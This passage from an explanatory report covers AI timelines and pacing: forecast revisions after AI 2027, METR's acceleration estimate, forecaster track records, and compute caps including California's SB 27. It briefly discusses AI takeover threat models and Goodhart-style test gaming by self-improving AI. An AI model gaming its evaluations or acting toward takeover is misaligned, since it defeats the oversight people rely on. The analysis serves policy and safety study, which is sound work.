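Investors are betting on much more. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that investment will average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the American canal, railroad or electrification booms took. This shows how confident investors are but doesn't establish whether they are right.

These figures are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. They also show that AI's capabilities can advance far ahead of its adoption, since AI was solving famous mathematical problems in the same months that most firms reported not using it at all.

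This evidence can't show how quickly people would adopt a much more capable system. Today's AI needs supervision, and a firm that doesn't find it worth the trouble might still adopt a system that does a whole job reliably. A slow start is also compatible with both camps' views, since electricity had little measurable effect for decades and then changed almost everything. *AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

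Economic data would also give poor early warning of an intelligence explosion. The research staff of a leading AI company number only in the thousands, and their work could speed up tenfold months before the change affected national output.

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everybody has them, with inventions that keep raising it. The microscope in their subtitle stands for tools that make research more productive. Later data could help show which kind of invention AI is. AI that mostly helps office workers write faster would be like the light bulb, and its effect on productivity growth would fade once every office had it. Evidence that AI speeds up research in many industries would favor MacAskill and Moorhouse, even if total output had barely moved.

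### Where the world changed within a year

Software security is the best counterexample to slow diffusion. Between January and mid-November 2026, people and AI systems recorded more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, as Clubic reported in November in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*.

Almost none of the usual delays apply to finding flaws in open-source software. Anyone can search the code without asking its owner, a computer can often confirm a flaw in minutes, and nobody has to redesign an organization before the first discovery is useful. In this case, a better model led to changes in the world within a few months.

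The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% while the total number of recorded flaws doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from perhaps 700 to 1,400. VulnCheck's count for the first half of the year had shown exploited flaws rising much more slowly than recorded ones. Either attackers caught up later in the year or the two counts measure slightly different things.

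This case supports both sides. Attackers did not suddenly exploit everything that AI could find, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that effects depend on what people do with a capability. But an entire profession's workload more than doubled in a year, and security teams couldn't control how quickly that happened. When a technology helps both attackers and defenders, a firm can't choose to adopt it slowly, because it has to keep up with its opponents.

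AI research resembles software security more than medicine. The work is digital, much of it gives quick feedback, and a company that builds a new tool can adopt it the same day. Slow diffusion through the rest of the economy would therefore do little to stop the feedback loop inside a laboratory, except by limiting the revenue that pays for chips. It would mostly delay the later effects on the wider economy.

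### Practice that a laboratory cannot provide

Tom Reed thinks slow diffusion would also hold back the AI itself. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), he accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI that improves itself against tests to become superb at the tests, but not necessarily at the abilities they are meant to measure.

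The argument starts from the observation that AI gets good at what it can practice. Programming is unusual because the internet holds a vast amount of the work itself, including the corrections people made to code, while for most other work it holds only descriptions. Someone can read every biography of every president without learning how to win an election. Reed thinks a language model is in the same position when it comes to running a company, negotiating with an armed group or designing a drone for a particular war.

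There are three obvious ways around this, and Reed rejects all of them:

- AI researchers might invent methods that learn from far fewer examples. Reed answers that for many tasks the number of usable examples is zero, and learning a thousand times more from each doesn't help.
- They might simulate the missing experience. But to build a good simulation of a market, they would have to know what its customers want, and often the customers themselves don't know until somebody offers them a product. Without access to the real thing, the AI also can't tell whether practice in the simulation is making it better.
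- They might build an AI that learns very quickly on the job, and release it only when it is ready. Reed doubts that they could recognize such an AI without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

If Reed is right, AI companies have to get their systems into ordinary workplaces before the systems can become superhuman at ordinary work. Slow diffusion would then limit how capable AI becomes, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think it mainly limits the effects of AI's capabilities.

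The evidence from 2026 fits the first half of the argument well. AI made its most dramatic advances in mathematics and code, where it can practice and check itself without limit, while the same companies' models did no better than chance at judging safety proposals. Reed's essay came out before most of those advances, so it partly predicted this pattern.

The second half is more doubtful. Reed lists Dwarkesh Patel among those who have put forward versions of this view, but Patel now argues that discoveries in AI research make models better at everything. The wide usefulness of reasoning models is some evidence for that. People also learn new jobs from very little experience. A new manager can run an unfamiliar department with general skills and a few months of mistakes. An AI that could learn as well as people do, with thousands of copies sharing what each had learned, could need much less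 deployment than Reed thinks.

AI companies already sell agents to firms in many industries, and every customer who agrees to share data provides some of the practice that Reed says is missing. Reed suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI might do best to pick industries and run businesses in them directly. That would avoid the wait for existing firms to reorganize, but they would still have to find customers, obtain licenses and learn from failures that take months to show up.

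## Forecasts and their record

A forecaster has to combine research returns, bottlenecks, benchmark trends and many other factors into one estimate of when an intelligence explosion will happen. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar scenario in 2021. That one ended in 2026, and he says he "chickened out" of going further.

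### How *AI 2027* gets its dates

The scenario follows a leading AI company through four milestones in 2027. Each has a multiplier, the forecasters' estimate of how much faster algorithms improve than they would if people did all the research.

- In March the company has a superhuman coder, which outperforms the best human engineers at coding. Algorithms improve 5 times faster.
- In August it has a superhuman AI researcher, and the multiplier is 25. A year of progress takes about two weeks.
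- In November it has a superintelligent AI researcher, far better than any human at AI research, and the multiplier is 250.
- In December it has superintelligence in every field, and the multiplier is 2,000.

The forecasters dated the first milestone largely by extrapolating METR's time horizon. For the later ones, they estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, then divided by the speedup from AI. A step that would take people five years takes about ten weeks at 25 times the speed. Whether 2027 brings an intelligence explosion or only a very good coding tool therefore depends on the size of the speedups, which nobody could measure in April 2025.

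In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains that the forecasters tried to describe the most likely course of events on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Many readers took 2027 as the date by which the forecasters thought superintelligence was more likely than not, but the most likely year can be well before the median. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 25% chance, 2028 a 20% chance, 2029 a 15% chance and spreads the rest over later decades has 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median.

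### A curve that reaches infinity from anywhere

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger attacked the extrapolation behind the first date. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected above all to a "superexponential" curve that the forecasters considered about as plausible as ordinary exponential growth. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the total time for all the doublings is:

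T·(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, however short it was at the start. An AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a working month (about 167 hours) after 28 months. One that starts with a one-second horizon, 900 times shorter, takes 39 months. With a constant doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add 44 months instead of 11. An AI with a horizon a billion times shorter than 15 minutes would still take only 44 months. The forecast therefore depends far more on the assumed 10% reduction in each successive doubling time than on what AI can do today.

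The forecasters replied that an infinite horizon is not absurd. A person who can run a ten-year project can probably run a twenty-year one, and an AI with the same general skills might have no limit on the length of task it could complete. They also thought it was better to publish a flawed model than a date without one, because critics could then see where the date came from. Their first point is a fair defense of a curve that eventually bends upward, but it doesn't show that the bend has already begun or that 10% is the right amount.

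Lifland released a revised model while titotal was still writing, but titotal thought most of the objections applied to it too. The project then built a new model. By August 2026 its forecasters had largely accepted the criticism of the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that relying on it has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an AI needs to replace human coders, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people who disagree about the upward bend get very different dates.

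Their favorite replacement uses coding uplift. They take the uplift minus 1, estimate its doubling time, and extrapolate to the level needed to fully automate coding. With each doubling, an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. This avoids the infinite horizon, but it relies on estimates of uplift, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

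### Later, then sooner

In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the forecasters now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and had moved their date for superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied to such reports in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, stressing that they had never been confident of 2027.

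In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had gone about 65% as fast as it predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At the 65% pace, the scenario's takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected it to take longer than that, because they thought growth in training compute and staff would slow.

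Then the dates moved closer again. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because many software improvements help a company only after it trains a new model.

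The largest revision came on November 10, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They count SAR as having arrived once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

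They infer from METR's report that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If the company is improving its models at twice the old pace, and would be improving them at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, then AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This speedup is five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

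They tried several methods of dating the SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research done at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift from each ECI point | July to December 2027 |
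| Keep only those runs of their August model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't assume that AI will speed up research any further, and none depends on a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. This makes the November forecast less vulnerable to titotal's objection than the original.

The methods share much of their evidence. Several use METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figures or both, so their agreement should reassure us less than agreement among five independent results would. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3. The February date is also the least trustworthy, because it comes from one part of a model that had just failed badly. Lifland and colleagues investigated the failure but reached no firm conclusion about its cause.

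Forecasters who push a date later for a year and then move it more than a year earlier in one autumn are at least responding to evidence. But these swings show how little evidence supports any particular date, so readers should be cautious about the current one.

### The case for twenty years

Epoch AI published the fullest skeptical forecast, Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), in the same month that *AI 2027* appeared. Erdil expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work, and noted that most people would find that aggressive. Amodei thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two or three years, while the economist William Nordhaus thought it could take more than a hundred.

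One of Erdil's reasons was that AI earned very little compared with what the world pays people for work they can do at a computer, and even rapid growth would take many years to close the gap. AI revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, and if that tripled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in a little over four years. Few businesses keep tripling at that size, but a simple extrapolation of revenue no longer points to the 2040s.

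Erdil also thought AI lacked abilities that people take for granted, such as pursuing a goal coherently for a long time, and that acquiring them would take far more compute. Later evidence has weakened this argument the most. The best models now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for more than a century. The argument still has some merit for less well-defined tasks, since OpenAI's agents fail about half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they attempt alone.

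Of the reasons for expecting timelines of decades, Erdil's doubt that software alone could drive an explosion has held up best. He argues that a vast AI workforce would run short of compute for experiments. METR's result is evidence against only the most severe version of that bottleneck. The case for decades therefore depends more on the compute argument than it did in 2025.

### A pilot study of what faster research would do

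METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asked how likely a sudden speedup in AI progress was and what it would do to the world. Most surveys ask when AI will reach some level of ability. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions.

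The main question was whether effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. This would require the exponential growth rate to at least triple, for example from tenfold a year to a thousandfold a year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then forecast again, supposing that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. Both groups would have changed their forecasts very little if AI had beaten people at the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research skill, since many participants already expected that to happen by 2027.

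Predictions about society were much further apart. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups' estimates rose when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap didn't close.

The written explanations suggest why. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do any job a person can, and expected such an AI to transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether the acceleration implied such an AI, and thought physical barriers and human intervention would limit the consequences either way. The larger dispute in this small group was therefore about whether fast AI research would change the world, which is the question where the evidence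 on diffusion matters most.

With 18 participants, these medians could have moved a lot if a few people had answered differently. METR also found signs that participants had interpreted "effective compute" in different ways, and it doesn't consider its experts representative of the field.

### Most forecasters expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some earlier forecasts, covering 18 months, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

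| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
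| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd had been more bullish than most on both tests. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

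The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found the same bias in an older set of predictions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyzes 38 resolved questions from a large tournament on existential risks. Participants underestimated progress on three benchmarks, superforecasters most of all. FRI's newer forecasts have fared no better. In spring 2026, its expert panel expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

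Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey by the group AI Digest. The survey's median forecasts for 2025 were about right on most benchmarks, but too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now.

Superforecasters twice underestimated ordinary progress, and they may well be underestimating automated research too. This weakens skeptical arguments that rely on their low forecasts, and the 8% in the pilot study deserves less weight as a result.

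### Faster than expected is different from accelerating

A forecast can be far too low even when progress is steady. If someone expects a score to rise 10 points a year and it rises 20 points in each of two years, the forecast is half the actual gain both times, but the score hasn't accelerated. Much of the recent error was of this kind. Todd explains that in early 2025 forecasters couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so Todd's own predictions often fell between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so those predictions were too low.

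Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a test that AI mostly fails, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as later going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects equal steps in percentage points will be surprised by how fast scores rise in the middle of the scale, even though the underlying ability is improving at a constant rate.

Revenue is an even weaker sign of an explosion, because it can be far higher than forecast even when AI is improving more slowly than forecast. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point. Yet the forecasters judged that overall progress was slower than in their scenario.

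A good score for *AI 2027* so far isn't much evidence for its ending. Its predictions for 2025 and most of 2026 describe a period when AI was only starting to speed up research, and a skeptic who thinks r is 0.7 could have made the same predictions for those years as a believer who thinks it is 1.4. METR's estimate of the speedup due to AI is a much better test of the scenario than any benchmark or revenue figure, which is why it changed the forecasters' views so much.

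### Dates for different things

Since METR's assessment, many people have announced new dates, often for different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists several things a "timeline" can refer to, including the arrival of an AI with a given capability, its effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible AI takeover. Mowshowitz thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year.

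Paul Christiano's prediction sounds the most extreme. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano said in November that very rapid progress is coming very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. One can take the warning seriously and still think a takeover in 2027 is unlikely. Dwarkesh Patel's date of 2030 is for superintelligence, not a takeover.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel a more carefully defined question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists.

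| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | possible within 6 to 12 months |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually every task and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
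| Patel | November 2026 | superintelligence | by 2030 |
| FRI superforecasters | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | median 2047 |
| FRI experts | April to May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | median 2050 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | automation of all remote work | about 2045 |
| Erdil | 2025 | US economic growth above 5% a year | 2055 to 2060 |

The same forecaster can give dates a decade or more apart for different events. The date in the last row, from *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, is 10 to 15 years later than Erdil's date for remote work. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects only a short gap between a SAR and an AI that can do all white-collar work, because it expects the SAR to build the second AI. The gap between two milestones therefore depends on whether there will be an explosion, so converting a forecast of one into a forecast of the other requires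 an assumption about whether there will be one.

The panel's median forecast of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, these median views imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and even odds only in the late 2050s.

Some of the disagreement remains when the milestones nearly match. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give white-collar AI, as they define it, at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, even though its AGI has to meet a lower standard of skill. The panel answered months before METR's assessment and the autumn's mathematical results, and its members would need time to recognize AGI and to see it on sale at an acceptable price. But such delays could account for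 only a few years of a gap of more than a decade.

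## Proposals to limit compute for frontier AI

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. Many people who take such forecasts seriously want what they call pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI through agreement, regulation or a company's own choice.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within about a week with four proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans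 thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

Most proposals restrict compute because chips are easier to control than ideas. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) points out that software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make, and inspectors can count them. Some proposals limit the size of a training run or the compute used to run a model. Others limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research, or make the company wait before it uses a new model internally, and a few would limit the capabilities of models directly.

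### Limits on training and running a model

Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to prohibit a runaway to superintelligence and to manage the general AI systems that fall short of it. He proposes hard caps of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the cap on running a model equals about 100,000 of these chips at full speed. A developer training at that rate would reach the training cap in about four months.

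The chips could help enforce such caps. A regulator could license each chip for a fixed amount of computation, after which it would stop working until the regulator renewed the license. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Aguirre notes that most modern phones already have hardware that blocks unapproved operating software.

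The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms would let developers do more with legal training runs.

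Capping only training runs has a weakness that Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a software overhang. If a government halts large training runs for a year while researchers make training ten times more efficient, the first run after the halt gets the whole tenfold gain at once. The unused methods could also leak to developers in other countries during the halt. Lifland therefore prefers to slow the research as well.

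### Limits on research and internal use

Two of the four August proposals would slow research directly. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving no more than 5% for making AI more capable. The other would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after its training ended. Lifland and colleagues would choose one of the two, possibly after a temporary pause on all improvements to frontier models.

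*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a tax on each company's research compute that rises with the amount it uses, up to a hard cap. A separate cap on individual training runs would make evasion harder. The tax is suited to harms that grow gradually with capability, while the hard cap is meant for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as a software intelligence explosion. The post's author isn't sure that a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but wants the policies worked out before they are needed.

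### Limits on capability itself

In October 2026, several speakers at The Curve, an annual AI conference in Berkeley, said that society might want to limit how intelligent future AI systems become. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that this could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. The conference rules kept Newton from naming the speakers, who gave few details. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called for "some kind of 'speed limit'" on recursive self-improvement.

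A limit on capability would address people's fears most directly, but it is the hardest to write into law. Regulators would have to decide what to measure, and AI progress looks different on different benchmarks. A developer also might not know how capable a model is until after training it, whereas it can calculate the size of a training run in advance. Newton adds that nobody can yet enforce a capability limit.

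The last of the August proposals would regulate risk instead. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under this cap for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system in principle because it rewards companies for using safer methods. They also warn that it relies on subjective judgments, which an incompetent or malicious government could misuse.

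### The reallocation plan, step by step

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's most concrete plan. A company would first show how it uses its compute, then shift most of its research compute to other uses.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours it used, who ran it, which model and data it involved, and whether the results feed into training.
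2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. AI and human reviewers then decide which jobs count as capabilities research. The category includes experiments, data generation, training, and the AI agents that help with any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle.
3. **Audited disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, and an independent auditor checks them.
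4. **Reallocation.** From January 2027, the company spends no more than 15% of its compute on capabilities research.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% to serve customers, 4% to check for misuse, and 4% for other research, including safety. In a second example, the capabilities share falls to about 20%, while the share for serving customers rises to 51% and the shares for misuse checks and other research rise to 11% each.

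These figures are invented, but a large research share is realistic. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

The auditor would have to verify that the company uses its known chips as it says, and that it has no others. Lifland argues that almost every kind of pacing needs both checks, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, if a rule banned using new models for research, a company could comply in its main data centers but break the rule using chips the auditor doesn't know about.

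Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement, such as MIRI's. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

### How much would a 15% cap slow research?

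Cutting capabilities research from 64% of a company's compute to 15% reduces the compute for that research by a factor of 4.3. If research output varies with the square root of compute, output falls by a factor of about 2.1. The August proposal, which leaves only 5%, would reduce compute by a factor of 12.8 and output by a factor of 3.6.

The square root depends on an assumption about how well labor can replace compute. It holds when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, labor and compute are equally important, and the amount of labor is unchanged. The table keeps the equal weights but varies σ. The last column shows the results with a thousand times as much labor, none of it affected by the cap.

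| σ | Fall in research output with today's labor | Fall with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 0.8 | 2.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 2.58 | 1.8 times | 1.01 times |

With today's amount of labor, most of these values of σ give similar estimates of the cap's effect, but with abundant labor the estimates differ widely. A cap on experiments stays effective however many AI researchers the company has if labor can't replace experiments, but it barely slows the company if labor replaces them easily. So a cap that affected only experiments would work best if skeptics are right that bottlenecks already make an explosion unlikely, and worst under the conditions that make an explosion most likely.

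Larsen and Dean avoid much of this problem by counting AI agents that do capabilities research toward the 15%. Once AI does all the research, a 4.3-fold cut in compute cuts both experiments and labor 4.3-fold. Research effort then falls by the same factor for any value of σ, because the formula's output shrinks in proportion when both inputs shrink equally. Progress might slow by less, since a smaller workforce duplicates less work. With the λ of 0.5 to 0.7 measured for agent swarms, it would slow by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8.

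The dispute about bottlenecks therefore matters most for labor that the cap doesn't cover. Today that includes the company's human researchers. Later it could include AI agents that a supplier runs on its own chips. If σ is high, a loophole that looks minor could therefore undo much of the cap's effect.

The length of the delay depends on when the explosion would otherwise have come and how long the cap lasts. At half speed, a company takes two years to make one year of progress, so the cap must hold for two years to produce a one-year delay. If progress is 4.3 times slower, a cap of about 16 months produces the same delay. If an explosion would otherwise come four months after the cap begins, halving the pace delays it by only four months. A permanent cap that halved the pace would delay an explosion otherwise expected in twenty years by another twenty.

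A percentage cap also allows more research as the company buys more chips. If its total compute triples every year, 15% of the new total will exceed 64% of the original total after about 16 months. The company would still do much less research than it would without the cap.

### California's SB 27

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would put two of these ideas into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe its main provisions:

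- Companies could use only a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- For a set period after the last change to a new frontier model, its developer could train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research.

Both rules would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the delay. They would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From July 2027, a state emergency agency could also limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

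The delay on internal use would have a larger effect as AI progress sped up. Suppose the uplift that researchers get from AI doubles every nine months. A nine-month delay would then give them half the uplift they would otherwise have. If the uplift were on course to double every month, the same delay would give them about one five-hundredth. In practice, the delay would stop such rapid doubling from starting, because each model would have to wait before it could help build the next. Lifland and colleagues therefore see the two rules as complementary, because the cap would slow research immediately and the delay would have more effect after AI had automated research.

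They support the bill with many reservations, although they have advised one of its co-sponsors. They call a delay of a year or so "quite optimistic". Independent checks of companies' compute reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Developers could measure their computing power by whichever method makes their research share look smallest. Startups could do AI research with a frontier company's newest models and pass the results back. This labor would fall outside the cap, and it would matter if σ is high.

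Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27. He would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but he now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. His support therefore depends on this forecast. The same package includes SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package's moratorium as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

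SB 27 is still a proposal. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the legislative session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, less than three months before the rules are supposed to start. Congress might also overrule the state. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal bill that would block state rules on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it.

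### Fixed thresholds lose their grip

A fixed cap on training operations gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^27 operations two years from now would be as good as one trained with 1.2 × 10^28 today. To keep the same limit on capability, Aguirre's cap would have to fall to about 8 × 10^25 over those two years, or to 10^25 if software improves tenfold a year, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI believes.

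SB 27 exempts models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues think that a new model below this threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that companies could use under a delay of several months. That requires very fast progress, because small models would take nearly two years to match one trained with 10^26 operations if training efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, and one year if it improved tenfold. But they are right that new small models gain on older large ones, and a company with a strong incentive to build good small models might catch up sooner. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

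*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests using a threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny. An outdated threshold then does less harm, because models above it are inspected and models below it aren't certified as safe. Regulators can also lower a threshold on a schedule, but they can't predict how fast algorithms will improve. A limit on research compute slows the discovery of better algorithms, so thresholds become outdated more slowly.

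Some compute would still escape the limit. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) warns that hidden chips become more dangerous as algorithms improve, at least if their owners have the best algorithms. If algorithms become 3.5 times more efficient each year, a secret project with 1% of a leading company's compute could train today's best model in under four years, or in two years if the annual gain is tenfold. This is a serious objection to an indefinite pause, but a weaker one to a one-year delay.

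### What counts as capabilities research

A company under a cap has a strong incentive to relabel its capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it safer, but it also makes it more useful, and a product team might learn something that improves the next model. Under the square-root assumption, if a company spent 15% of its compute on declared capabilities research and hid another 15% in other categories, its output would fall by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2.1.

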